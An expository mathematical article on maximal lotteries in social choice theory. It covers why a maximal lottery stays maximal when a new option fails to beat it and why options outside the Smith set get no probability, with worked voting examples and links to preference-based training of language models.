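# Stability of maximal lotteries when new options fail to beat the current lottery

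## Maximal lotteries and what it means to beat one

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over options that no single option beats in an expected pairwise vote. The term comes from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. The group decides by drawing an option from the distribution. If one option beats all the others head to head, it gets all the probability. If majority preferences form a cycle, the probability spreads over several options. The idea dates from the 1960s, and researchers have recently recognised it as the target of some methods for training language models on human comparisons.

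If a group has made a choice and a new option loses to it in a direct comparison, most people would say the choice should not change. Yet some well-known voting rules, including the Borda count, can switch to a different winner when such an option is added. Whether maximal lotteries avoid this depends on what it means for an option to lose to a lottery, so this section begins with the definitions.

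### Menus, margins and lotteries

The menu is the finite set of options from which the group chooses. For two options x and y on the menu, the margin M(x,y) is the number of people who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. If M(x,y) is positive, x beats y. It follows from the definition that M(y,x) = −M(x,y) and M(x,x) = 0.

Machine learning researchers usually work with win rates instead. The win rate of x over y is the share of voters who prefer x, with an indifferent voter counting as half. The margin, as a share of all voters, is twice the win rate minus one. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses this conversion. If four of five voters prefer x and the fifth prefers y, the margin is 3, or 0.6 of the voters, and the win rate is 0.8. A margin of zero corresponds to a win rate of one half. Nothing below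 depends on whether margins are headcounts or shares, because dividing a margin by the number of voters does not change its sign.

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option on the menu. Large menus often don't have one. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) cites simulations with 15 voters whose preferences followed a spatial model common in political science. A Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% of the time with fifty. Without a Condorcet winner, every option loses to or ties with some other option.

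A lottery p gives each option x a probability p(x), and the support of p is the set of options with positive probability. (A definite choice is just a lottery with one option in its support.) The expected margin of p over an option z is the average of M(x,z) when x is a draw from p:

g_p(z) = Σ p(x) · M(x,z), summing over all x on the menu.

The option z beats the lottery p if g_p(z) is negative. Equivalently, suppose we repeatedly draw an option from p, pick a person at random, and ask whether they prefer the drawn option or z. Then z beats p if it wins more than half of these comparisons in the long run, where drawing z itself counts as half a win.

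Whether an option beats a lottery depends on an average. An option can therefore beat the lottery's most likely outcome without beating the lottery, and it can beat the lottery while losing to one of the options in the lottery's support. The five-voter example below includes both cases.

### The definition

A maximal lottery on a menu is a lottery p such that

g_p(y) ≥ 0 for every option y on the menu.

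There is one inequality per option, and together they mean that nothing on the menu beats p. ML(A) is the set of all maximal lotteries on menu A. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) defines maximal lotteries by these inequalities and describes these lotteries as "probabilistic weak Condorcet winners".

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) instead requires p to have a nonnegative expected margin against every lottery q over the options. The two definitions pick out the same lotteries. The expected margin of p against q is the average of the numbers g_p(y) with weights q(y), so it is nonnegative whenever every g_p(y) is. Conversely, each option is itself a lottery, so a p that meets the second definition also has a nonnegative g_p(y) for every option y. It is therefore enough to check p against each option.

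When there is a Condorcet winner w, the only maximal lottery puts all its probability on w. That lottery satisfies every inequality, because M(w,y) is positive for every other y. Any other lottery gives some probability to options that w beats, so its expected margin over w is negative, and w beats it.

### A worked example with five voters

Take three options, a, b and c, and five voters:

- two voters rank a first, then b, then c;
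- two voters rank b first, then c, then a;
- one voter ranks c first, then a, then b.

Three of the five voters prefer a to b, four prefer b to c, and three prefer c to a. The margins are therefore M(a,b) = 1, M(b,c) = 3 and M(c,a) = 1. The majorities form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

Every option loses to another by majority vote: c beats a, a beats b, and b beats c by four votes to one. Choosing by lottery can avoid this, but some lotteries can also be beaten. If each option has a one-third chance, the lottery's expected margin over b is 1/3 − 3/3 = −2/3 votes, so b beats it, winning about 57% of comparisons. Picking a voter at random and taking that voter's favourite gives a and b a two-fifths chance each and c one fifth. Option a beats that lottery, winning 52% of comparisons.

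To find a lottery that nothing beats, write out the three inequalities for an unknown p:

- over a: p(c) − p(b) ≥ 0;
- over b: p(a) − 3p(c) ≥ 0;
- over c: 3p(b) − p(a) ≥ 0.

Reading them from the bottom up, 3p(b) is at least p(a), which is at least 3p(c), which is at least 3p(b). The chain ends where it began, so all of these quantities are equal, and p(a) = 3p(b) = 3p(c). Since the probabilities sum to one, the only solution is 3/5 for a, 1/5 for b and 1/5 for c. The check is short:

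| Option y | Expected margin of the lottery over y |
| --- | --- |
| a | 3/5 · 0 + 1/5 · (−1) + 1/5 · 1 = 0 |
| b | 3/5 · 1 + 1/5 · 0 + 1/5 · (−3) = 0 |
| c | 3/5 · (−1) + 1/5 · 3 + 1/5 · 0 = 0 |

Option c beats a, and a comes up 60% of the time, but c still only breaks even against the lottery because it loses so badly to b.

The three zeros occur because every option in the support of a maximal lottery has an expected margin of zero. If the lottery is played against an independent copy of itself, the expected margin is zero because each M(x,y) cancels against M(y,x). This margin is also the average of g_p(x) over the support, and none of the terms is negative, so all of them must be zero.

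Option a gets the most probability even though b has the better record. Option b wins by three votes and loses by one, while a wins by one and loses by one. The probabilities of a maximal lottery do not measure quality. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Here b beats c by three votes, so any probability on c helps b against the lottery. Only a can offset this, and a beats b by a single vote, so the lottery needs three parts of a for each part of c.

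A small change in the votes can remove the need for chance. If the fifth voter moved a above c, a would beat both rivals by three votes to two. It would then be the Condorcet winner, and the maximal lottery would select it with certainty.

### The game behind the lottery

The same object appears in game theory. Two players each name an option in secret. If the first names x and the second names y, the first scores M(x,y) points and the second scores −M(x,y). The game is zero-sum, because one player's gain is the other's loss, and symmetric, because both players have the same options and swapping their choices swaps their scores. Rock-paper-scissors is a familiar example, and the five-voter example is rock-paper-scissors with different points for different wins.

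Rivest and Shen, in *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory*, treat the game as a contest between two voting systems. Each system picks a winner from the same ballots, and it does well if voters tend to prefer its winner to the other's. A lottery p is then a strategy. A player who draws from p gets on average at least the smallest of the numbers g_p(y), whatever the opponent does. An optimal strategy maximizes this guaranteed average.

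John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers every zero-sum game with two players and finitely many options. Each such game has a value v: the first player has a strategy that secures at least v on average, and the second has a strategy that holds the first to at most v. In a symmetric game v must be zero. Anything the first player can secure, the second can secure too by copying the strategy, and their gains always sum to zero, so neither can secure a positive amount. The first player's optimal strategy therefore secures exactly zero, which means g_p(y) ≥ 0 for every y. That is the definition of a maximal lottery, so every finite menu has at least one. (Ties among the margins can allow several.)

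The argument assumes only that the margins have mirror symmetry, so the majorities need not be consistent with any ranking of the options. Once the margins are known, finding the lottery takes little computation, because it only requires solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. The lottery usually involves little randomness. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with up to 30 options in which the support contained fewer than four options on average.

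### Origins and other names

The mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed a slightly different version of the idea in 1965. As Brandl and colleagues note, he used only the sign of each margin, so a win by one vote counted as much as a win by a thousand. In the five-voter example, every option has one win and one loss, so his version gives each a probability of one third. But b beats that lottery when the size of the margins counts.

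Fishburn (1984), in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, developed the rule in more detail and gave axioms to justify it. Fishburn's version covered both signs and full margins. Economists, political scientists and computer scientists later arrived at the same lotteries or close variants, often independently, which is why the concept has so many names.

In machine learning, the most common name for a maximal lottery is "von Neumann winner", which comes from *Contextual Dueling Bandits* by Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015). In a dueling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks two actions and observes only which one wins a noisy contest. A search engine does this when it shows users a blend of two rankings and records their clicks. Earlier work had mostly assumed that a Condorcet winner exists. Dudík and colleagues dropped that assumption and looked instead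 for a distribution over actions that has at least a 50% chance of winning against every action. This condition is the same as the inequalities above, with margins written as shares. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) pursued the same goal in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* for human preferences that no reward function can reproduce. Swamy and colleagues call such a distribution the "minimax winner".

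### Responses as options

To apply this voting framework to language models, we can treat the possible responses to a fixed prompt as the options. A language model already gives each response a probability, so for that prompt the model is a lottery.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) proposed a training method on this basis in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They first train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts how often people prefer one to the other. They then look for a policy (a language model treated as a rule for producing responses) whose worst-case win rate against any other policy is as high as possible. Payoffs in this game are win rates, so its value is one half instead of zero. Doubling the win rates and subtracting one turns it into the game of margins. Halpern and colleagues state that the solution is exactly the maximal lottery when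 there is one prompt, a finite set of candidate responses and no regularisation. In practice, training penalises moving away from the starting model, which shifts the solution.

One example from Munos and colleagues has three responses and three types of people, and each type has a preference between only two of the responses. Type 1 prefers the second response to the first, type 2 prefers the first to the third, and type 3 prefers the third to the second. Suppose the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population. Their formula for the equilibrium gives 35% to the first response, 35% to the second and 30% to the third. The rule for three-way cycles gives the same result, because the margin between the first two responses is 30% of the population and the other two margins are 35%.

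Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that the worst-case objective yields a maximal lottery if an indifferent person counts as half a vote for each side. Comparison data usually record only which response a person clicked. If indifferent people click either response with equal chance, the recorded win rates already count them as half a vote for each side on average. A habit of clicking whichever response appears first would distort these rates, so Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend randomising the order.

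They also tested this by fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, on 2,048 synthetic comparisons from a population whose preferences among red, green and blue formed a cycle. A method from the Nash learning family produced a model that named each colour about a third of the time, which is the maximal lottery for that population. The test used one prompt and three one-word answers, so it was close to the textbook game and far from open-ended text, where nobody can list every possible response.

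## Why the lottery survives an option that does not beat it

Suppose a group has found a maximal lottery p on a menu A of responses, and someone then proposes a new option z. People keep their opinions about the old options and only have to decide where z belongs among them. Does the group have to work out a new lottery?

If a new option z does not beat a maximal lottery p, then p stays maximal on the larger menu. The definition of a maximal lottery has one inequality per option, so adding z adds only the requirement that z not beat p. A second result shows that if z strictly loses to p, no lottery that gives z positive probability is maximal on the larger menu.

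### One more inequality

Write A + z for the larger menu. A lottery on A is also a lottery on A + z, with probability zero on z. The basic result is:

A lottery p that is maximal on A is also maximal on A + z if and only if g_p(z) ≥ 0.

The lottery p is maximal on A + z exactly when its expected margin g_p is nonnegative over every option in A and over z. For each y in A, g_p(y) is the average of M(x,y) over x drawn from p. Since p never draws z, adding z doesn't change this average, which is nonnegative because p is maximal on A. So p remains maximal if and only if g_p(z) ≥ 0.

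In the two-player game, adding an option gives the opponent one more move, and p remains optimal unless the opponent gains on average by playing that move against p.

This assumes that adding z does not change the margins between the old options. If seeing z led some voters to reconsider how they rank a and b, the group would have to check the old inequalities again.

### Why no other lottery brings the new option in

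The basic result says that p stays maximal, but not that it stays the only maximal lottery. For all it says, A + z could have a second maximal lottery that gives z a good chance of being the outcome. The stronger result excludes this when z strictly loses:

If some maximal lottery p on A has g_p(z) > 0, then no maximal lottery on A + z gives z any probability. The maximal lotteries on A + z are then exactly the maximal lotteries on A that z does not beat.

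For the proof, let q be any maximal lottery on A + z. No lottery has a positive expected margin over q, so the expected margin of p over q is at most zero. But this margin is also the average of g_p(y) when y is a draw from q, which is

q(z) · g_p(z) + Σ q(y) · g_p(y), summing over all y in A.

Every term in the sum is nonnegative because p is maximal on A, so the whole expression is at least q(z) · g_p(z). The two bounds together imply that q(z) · g_p(z) is at most zero. Since g_p(z) is positive, q(z) must be zero.

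Therefore q uses only old options. No option in A beats q, so q is maximal on A, and z does not beat q either. Conversely, the basic result shows that if z does not beat a lottery that is maximal on A, the lottery stays maximal after z is added.

If p was the only maximal lottery on A, it is also the only one on A + z. This covers many elections, since Brandl and Brandt note that there is exactly one maximal lottery whenever an odd number of voters submit strict rankings. (If g_p(z) is exactly zero, p still survives, but the proof no longer excludes other maximal lotteries that use z.)

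When there are several old maximal lotteries, z can eliminate some of them without getting any probability itself. Suppose ten voters split 5–5 between x and y, so that every mixture of the two is maximal. Then z is added, and it loses to x by 8–2 but beats y by 6–4. A mixture that gives y probability t has an expected margin over z of 6(1 − t) − 2t, or 6 − 8t. It remains maximal exactly when this margin is not negative, which means t is at most 3/4.

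Suppose a new option z strictly loses to some maximal lottery p on A. Then any option x that has positive probability in some maximal lottery on A still has positive probability in one on A + z. Let q be a maximal lottery on A that includes x. Mixing a small amount of q into p gives a lottery that also includes x and is still maximal on A. If the amount is small enough, the mixture's expected margin over z is still positive, so it is maximal on A + z too.

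### Two new options that beat the same rivals

In the five-voter example, the maximal lottery gives 3/5 to a and 1/5 each to b and c. Now add an option d, so that the rankings become:

- a, d, b, c (two voters);
- b, d, c, a (one voter);
- b, c, a, d (one voter);
- c, a, d, b (one voter).

Alternatively, go back to the original three options and add e instead:

- a, e, b, c (two voters);
- b, e, c, a (two voters);
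- c, a, e, b (one voter).

Deleting d or e from these lists restores the original rankings. Both new options beat b and c and lose to a. They differ only in two of the margins.

| New option | Against a | Against b | Against c | Expected margin of the old lottery over it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| d | loses 4–1 | wins 3–2 | wins 3–2 | 3/5 · 3 − 1/5 · 1 − 1/5 · 1 = 7/5 |
| e | loses 3–2 | wins 3–2 | wins 4–1 | 3/5 · 1 − 1/5 · 1 − 1/5 · 3 = −1/5 |

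Option d beats two of the three options in the support, but it wins only 36% of its comparisons with draws from the lottery. The old lottery therefore stays maximal, and by the stronger result it is still the only maximal lottery. Option e wins 52% of its comparisons, so the old lottery is no longer maximal when e is added.

The new lottery on a, b, c and e gives 3/5 to a, 1/5 to c and 1/5 to e. Its expected margins are zero over a, c and e, and 1/5 over b. Option e has taken b's place because it also loses to a by one vote and beats c by three, and it beats b.

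Whether the lottery survives a new option depends on how that option does on average against the whole lottery. A group can estimate this average by drawing options from p and asking people to compare them with the new one. The number of support members that the new option beats is a poor guide, and so is a comparison with only the most likely outcome, since a beats both d and e.

### Several new options at once

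Both results extend to a batch of new options. If p is maximal on A, it stays maximal when the whole batch is added if and only if g_p(z) ≥ 0 for every z in the batch. The group can therefore test the new options one by one.

The margins among the new options don't matter, even if one beats all the others unanimously or they form cycles, because p never draws any of them. The expected margin of p over a mixture of new options is the weighted average of its expected margins over each, so if none of them beats p, no mixture does. The stronger result requires one maximal lottery p that has a positive expected margin over every option in the batch. The same calculation then shows that none of them gets any probability.

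*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) shows how this works with a budget example, where a lottery represents shares instead of chances. One hundred delegates vote on four proposals for dividing a country's tax revenue between departments. The first three proposals form a majority cycle, and the maximal lottery gives them weights of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. The group can adopt a blend of the three budgets in those proportions. The fourth proposal beats the second by 55–45 but loses to the first and third by 90–10 each. The blend's expected margin over it is 65 votes, so the fourth proposal gets no weight.

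Suppose delegates add a fifth proposal, and the same blend is also maximal when the fifth replaces the fourth. Then the blend is maximal when all five are available, and the delegates do not need to vote on the fourth against the fifth to establish this.

### Removing options that the lottery does not use

If p is maximal on a menu, deleting options to which p gives no probability leaves it maximal, because the deletion only removes inequalities that p must satisfy.

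A new option can change a unique maximal lottery only if it receives some probability itself. Suppose p is the only maximal lottery on A, and let q be a maximal lottery on A + z that gives z no probability. Then q is still maximal when z is deleted, so q must be p. Therefore, if p is not maximal on A + z, every maximal lottery on A + z gives z some probability.

A new candidate can change the maximal lottery only if that candidate has a chance of winning under the new lottery. Maximal lotteries therefore avoid a problem people often complain about in elections, where a candidate with no chance of winning changes who wins.

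### Contraction and expansion

The economist Amartya Sen studied similar requirements for a single person choosing from a menu. His contraction condition, α, requires that an option chosen from a menu is still chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. His expansion condition, γ, requires that an option chosen from each of two menus is also chosen from the two combined. Sen proved in 1971 that a person's choices from finite menus satisfy both conditions exactly when there is a fixed preference relation under which the person always chooses the options that are at least as good as everything else on the menu.

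Voting rules that pick options have trouble satisfying contraction. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (Holliday, Norman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three voters, whose rankings are a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. The rankings are symmetric, so a rule that treats voters alike and options alike must declare all three options tied. Contraction then requires b to be among the winners when only a and b are available, even though two of the three voters prefer a to b.

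Maximal lotteries avoid the conflict because the outcome chosen is a lottery. In this example, the maximal lottery gives each option probability one third. Removing c makes that lottery unavailable, so contraction doesn't constrain the new choice, and all the probability can go to a. This also shows a limitation of contraction, which ensures that the lottery is still chosen when options with zero probability are removed, but not when an option with positive probability is removed.

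Brandl and colleagues call the combination of α and γ, applied to lotteries, agenda-consistency. Take two overlapping menus A and B, and a lottery p that uses only options found in both. Agenda-consistency requires that p is chosen from both A and B if and only if it is chosen from the combined menu. Maximal lotteries satisfy this because no option in the combined menu beats p exactly when no option in A beats p and no option in B beats p.

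The basic result is a special case of this. Let the second menu B consist of the support of p and the new option z. Every option in the support has an expected margin of zero against p, so p is maximal on B exactly when z does not beat it. In that case, expansion implies that p is also maximal on A + z. The stronger result does not follow this way, because α and γ do not rule out that another lottery, one that gives z positive probability, also becomes maximal. Its proof needed the fact that p's gain against q is q's loss.

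Brandl and Brandt's work on convex preferences explains why lotteries can meet both conditions. Say that the group prefers lottery p to lottery q if p has a positive expected margin over q. A maximal lottery is one to which the group prefers no other available lottery. This preference relation stays the same when the menu changes, so a new option only adds comparisons. The relation can have cycles, which would normally leave some menus without a best choice. Brandl and Brandt show that Sen's theorem has a counterpart for lotteries in which continuity and convexity replace the ban on cycles. (Convexity here means, roughly, that if the group prefers each of two lotteries to a third, it also prefers any mixture of the two to the third.)

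A related condition holds for the essential set, which contains every option that has positive probability in at least one maximal lottery. *Aggregation of preferences with a variable set of alternatives* (Laslier, 2000) studies this set, which satisfies the strong superset property: deleting options outside the set does not change it. Most of the proof follows from the stronger result above. In a zero-sum game, any option that no optimal strategy uses loses strictly to at least one optimal strategy. So if z is outside the essential set of A + z, some maximal lottery p has g_p(z) > 0. By that result, z then gets no probability and does not remove any old option from the essential set, so the set is the same with or without z.

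Laslier also shows that the essential set is the smallest choice rule that has this property and three others, one of which is that duplicating an option makes no difference.

### Rules that pick single options

A similar principle exists for voting rules that choose candidates instead of lotteries. Holliday and Pacuit (2020) call it stability for winners in *Split Cycle*. If *a* would win without *b*, and more voters prefer *a* to *b* than *b* to *a*, then *a* should still win when *b* joins.

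Common voting rules lack this stability. Holliday and Pacuit discuss a simplified version of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, with 100 voters. A Democrat would beat a Progressive by 66–34. A Republican then joins the race, whom the Democrat would also beat, by 63–37. Instant-runoff voting first eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, which is now the Democrat with 29, and the Progressive goes on to win. The maximal lottery selects the Democrat with certainty both before and after the Republican enters.

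When the lottery puts all its probability on a single option w, the test in the basic result is just whether z beats w. The two principles therefore agree for a Condorcet winner, but they differ when there are cycles.

For rules that pick candidates, stability conflicts with decisiveness. Holliday and colleagues consider elections in which no two pairwise margins are equal, so that no symmetry forces a tie. They prove that no rule that treats voters alike and candidates alike can always pick a single winner in such elections while meeting an expansion condition very close to stability for winners. Four candidates are enough to produce the conflict. Minimax, Ranked Pairs and Beat Path pick one winner in these elections but violate the condition. Split Cycle, the rule that Holliday and Pacuit propose, satisfies it but sometimes leaves several winners. In their simulations of very large electorates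 with 20 candidates, Split Cycle left 1.42 winners on average, while the Uncovered Set, which also satisfies the condition, left 4.56.

The later paper *Stable Voting* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2021) weakens the principle in response to the conflict. A candidate with this kind of claim may lose, but only in a tiebreaker with another candidate who has the same kind of claim.

Maximal lotteries avoid the conflict by selecting a lottery over the options instead of a single option. There is usually exactly one maximal lottery, and it is stable, but the group may still need a random draw to reach a decision. This counts as a solution only if the group accepts deciding by chance.

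The stability also belongs to the lottery as a whole, and the individual options in it don't inherit it. Consider five voters with the rankings:

- a, f, b, c;
- f, b, c, a;
- b, c, a, f;
- c, a, f, b;
- c, f, a, b.

Without f, a beats b by 3–2, b beats c by 3–2, and c beats a by 4–1. The maximal lottery gives 1/5 to a, 3/5 to b and 1/5 to c. When f is added, it loses to a and c by 3–2 but beats b by 4–1. Because b has most of the probability, the lottery's expected margin over f is 1/5 − 9/5 + 1/5 = −7/5 votes, so f beats the lottery. The new maximal lottery gives 1/5 to b, 3/5 to c and 1/5 to f. Option a drops out because c, which beats it by 4–1, now has most of the probability. Stability for winners would have kept a among the winners, since a beats f.

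### The difference from Arrow's condition

The stability of maximal lotteries differs from independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, though the two are easy to confuse. Under Arrow's condition, the group's preference between two options should depend only on how individuals compare those two, so it should stay the same when people change their minds about other options. The results above instead keep people's opinions fixed and change which options are available. The names add to the confusion because, as Brandl and colleagues point out, John Nash used "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for what is now Sen's α.

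Maximal lotteries are also connected to Arrow's condition, because whether the group prefers lottery p to lottery q by expected margin depends only on how people compare the options that p and q use. Brandl and Brandt prove that, under their assumptions about preferences over lotteries, only this way of forming group preferences satisfies Arrow's condition, treats all voters alike and respects unanimous preferences. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite this theorem in their case for maximal lotteries in AI alignment. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) uses maximal lotteries to compare AI systems across tasks and also lists independence of irrelevant alternatives among the rule's advantages.

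The relative probabilities of two options can still depend on the rest of the menu. In the original five-voter example, when only a and b are available, a beats b by 3–2, so the maximal lottery selects a with certainty. If c is then added, it beats a by 3–2 and therefore beats the lottery. The majorities now form a cycle, and the new lottery gives 3/5 to a and 1/5 each to b and c. The probability of b has risen from zero to 1/5, although no voter has changed their mind about a and b.

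Option b lost to the old lottery, but it returns because the new lottery includes c, which b beats by 4–1. Losing to the current lottery is therefore no reason to delete an option permanently. If a new option changes the lottery, the group has to reconsider the options it had left unused.

### Why the size of a win matters

Both proofs use only the mirror symmetry of the margins, M(y,x) = −M(x,y), so they also work if the group counts only the sign of each margin, as in Kreweras's version. They work with cubed margins too, or with any other scale that keeps this symmetry. But the maximal lotteries and the test for new options depend on the scale, and an option can pass the test on one scale and fail it on another.

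Option d, for example, loses clearly to the old lottery when full margins are used. With signs only, the old lottery is uniform on a, b and c, and d loses to a but beats b and c. The lottery's expected score against d is therefore 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so d beats it. The new lottery is uniform on a, c and d, which form a cycle: a beats d, d beats c, and c beats a. Option b gets zero probability because a and d beat it and it beats only c. The sign-only version can't distinguish d from e, since both have the same wins and losses against a, b and c.

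A group that wants to narrow the field as much as possible has a reason to ignore the size of wins. In *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions*, Brandt, Seedig and colleagues (2020) study rules that depend only on which option wins each pairwise contest, assuming no ties. They call such a rule stable if adding or removing unchosen options never changes the set it chooses. The support of the sign-only lottery is stable, and they prove that no stable rule is more selective.

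The argument for full margins comes from combining electorates. If two separate groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, it seems reasonable that they should also choose it when they vote together. Brandl and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries based on full margins have this property, but the sign-only version lacks it. For example, suppose one group prefers a to b by three votes, b to c by one and c to a by one, while the other prefers b to a by one vote, c to b by one and a to c by three. When only signs count, each group has a three-way cycle and chooses the uniform lottery. Together, however, they prefer a to b and a to c by two votes each, so a is the Condorcet winner and the sign-only version chooses it with certainty.

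When only the signs of the margins count, a single vote can also change whether a new option beats the old lottery. In the example with d, suppose one of the two voters with the ranking a, d, b, c swaps d and b, so that b now beats d by 3–2. Under signs alone, d beats the old lottery before the swap and loses to it afterward. With full margins, d loses in both cases, by an average of 7/5 votes before the swap and 9/5 after.

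## Why options outside the Smith set get no probability

To test a new option against a maximal lottery, a group usually needs the lottery's probabilities and the sizes of the margins, but sometimes it only needs to know which options beat which. If every option in some set beats every option outside it, a maximal lottery uses only options from that set, however narrow the wins are. Social choice theorists call the smallest such set the Smith set.

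### Finding the Smith set

A non-empty set of options is dominant if each member beats every option outside it. The whole menu is dominant, since there is nothing outside it to beat. Of any two dominant sets, one contains the other. Otherwise the first would have a member x outside the second, and the second would have a member y outside the first, so x and y would have to beat each other. The dominant sets are therefore nested, and on a finite menu there is a smallest one, called the Smith set and written S. If there is a Condorcet winner, S contains only that option.

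As an example, take nine voters and four options:

- four voters rank h first, then a, b, c;
- three voters rank b first, then c, a, h;
- two voters rank c first, then a, b, h.

Option a beats b by 6–3, b beats c by 7–2, and c beats a by 5–4. More voters rank option h first than any other option, but h loses to each of the others by 5–4.

To find S, we start with an option that has the most pairwise wins. It must belong to S, because members of S beat everything outside S, while an outside option can beat only other outside options. We then add every option that some current member fails to beat, and repeat until none are left. In the example, a, b and c have two wins each, so we can start with a. It fails to beat c, so we add c, and c fails to beat b, so we add b. All three beat h, so S = {a, b, c}.

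The search never adds an option from outside S, because every member of S beats every option outside it. When the search stops, the options it has collected form a dominant set, which can't be smaller than S.

The Smith set is also called the "top cycle". Brandt and Lederer (2021), in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*, describe it as the set of options from which a chain of pairwise wins or ties leads to every other option. (Chains that use only wins define the Schwartz set, which can be smaller when there are ties.) The Smith set depends only on which option wins each pairwise vote, not on the size of the margins.

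### The proof

For any menu A with Smith set S, the maximal lotteries on A are exactly the maximal lotteries on S:

ML(A) = ML(S).

The proof takes S as the initial menu and treats all other options as newcomers added all at once. Let p be any lottery on S, and let z be any newcomer. Every option in S beats z, so the expected margin g_p(z) is an average of positive numbers and is therefore positive. This holds in particular when p is maximal on S, so the stronger stability result from the previous section applies. By that result, no maximal lottery on A gives any newcomer positive probability, and the maximal lotteries on A are those in ML(S) that no newcomer beats. Since no newcomer beats any lottery on S, every lottery in ML(S) is maximal on A.

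In the nine-voter example, we can delete h and apply the rule for three-way cycles. The margins are M(a,b) = 3, M(b,c) = 5 and M(c,a) = 1, so the maximal lottery gives 5/9 to a, 1/9 to b and 3/9 to c. Option h gets probability 0, although four of the nine voters rank it first.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove the containment more directly in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, and their argument shows how to improve a lottery that strays outside S. Suppose a lottery q gives probability ε to options outside S. Change it so that whenever the draw falls outside S, the group draws again. Now compare the new lottery with q. With probability 1 − ε, the draw from q is inside S. In that case both draws have the same distribution, and the expected margin is zero. With probability ε, the draw from q is outside S, and the new lottery's draw beats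 it. The new lottery therefore has a positive expected margin over q, so q was not maximal. (If q never draws from S, redrawing doesn't help, but then every member of S beats q.)

In the example, each member of S beats h by one vote. A lottery that selects h 10% of the time loses to its redrawn version by an average of 0.1 votes.

### What a group can learn from majorities alone

Suppose a new option z loses to every member of the current Smith set S. Then S is still dominant on the larger menu. No smaller set has become dominant, because a dominant set inside S would also have been dominant before z was added. The Smith set and the maximal lotteries are therefore unchanged.

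To reach this conclusion, the group needs to know only which option wins each vote between z and a member of S, not the margins or the lottery itself. So if a survey gets the margins wrong but the majorities right, the computed probabilities within S may be off, but every option outside S still gets zero probability.

The choice of scale doesn't matter either. An option that loses to every member of S has a negative average result against any lottery on S, on every scale that keeps the same winners. It therefore can't lose to such a lottery when full margins count and beat it when only their signs do, as option d did with the old lottery in the previous section.

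If some member of the old Smith set S fails to beat z, then z is in the new Smith set. If z beats every option on the old menu, it is the Condorcet winner and the only member of the new Smith set. Otherwise, the new Smith set contains z and all of S. To see why, let T be the new Smith set without z. If T is not empty, its members beat every old option outside T, so T is dominant on the old menu and must contain all of S. Some member of S fails to beat z, so z must also be in the new Smith set.

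A new option can also bring previously excluded options into the Smith set. With only a and b from the original five-voter example, the Smith set is {a}. Adding c, which beats a but loses to b, makes it {a, b, c}. In such cases, the group can no longer tell from the majorities alone what happens to the lottery and has to compute expected margins.

### Independence of Smith-dominated alternatives

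A closely related requirement in voting theory is independence of Smith-dominated alternatives, which a rule satisfies if adding or removing candidates outside the Smith set never changes the result. Maximal lotteries satisfy it because ML(A) = ML(S). Ranked Pairs and Beat Path, which pick candidates rather than lotteries, also satisfy it.

Under instant-runoff voting, adding an option outside the Smith set can change the winner. If the nine voters choose among only a, b and c, c has the fewest first places and goes out, and a then defeats b by 6–3. If h also runs, a has no first places and goes out first, then c goes out, and b defeats h by 5–4. So adding h changes the winner from a to b, even though a, b and c each beat h head-to-head.

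The independence condition requires more than choosing from the Smith set. For example, a rule that picks the member of the Smith set with the most first places never selects h, but it picks b when h is on the ballot and a when h is not. Any rule that satisfies independence must choose from the Smith set, because deleting every candidate outside the set doesn't change the result.

Any voting rule satisfies the condition if the group first deletes every option outside the Smith set and then applies the rule to the rest. For maximal lotteries, this step does not change the outcome, though it can reduce the computation.

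### Members of the Smith set can also get nothing

An option can be in the Smith set and still get no probability. For example, option d from the previous section joins the Smith set because it beats b and c, which belong to the cycle. But d loses to the lottery on average, so the lottery doesn't change.

An option can even enter the Smith set when everyone prefers some other option to it. Take three voters with the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Now insert a new option k directly below c on every ballot:

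- a, b, c, k;
- b, c, k, a;
- c, k, a, b.

All three voters prefer c to k, but k beats a by 2–1, so k belongs to the Smith set. The old lottery gives one third to each of a, b and c. Its expected margin over k is (−1 + 1 + 3)/3 = 1 vote, so k gets no probability.

The same is true of any option that everyone ranks below some other option. If all voters prefer c to k, then c does at least as well as k against every option, and better against k. If a lottery gives k some probability, moving that probability to c produces a lottery that beats the original, so the original can't be maximal.

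Brandt and Lederer think the main disadvantage of using the Smith set as a voting rule is that it includes such options. They consider this tolerable because most real elections have a Condorcet winner, in which case the Smith set contains only that candidate.

On large menus, the Smith set may exclude very little. Berchenko and Liu (2026), in *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture*, study a fixed odd number of voters who rank the options completely at random. As the number of options n grows, the probability that the Smith set excludes any option tends to zero, shrinking like n^(−1/2) with three voters and n^(−2/3) with five. They are motivated partly by language models, where a small panel of people may judge a very large pool of responses.

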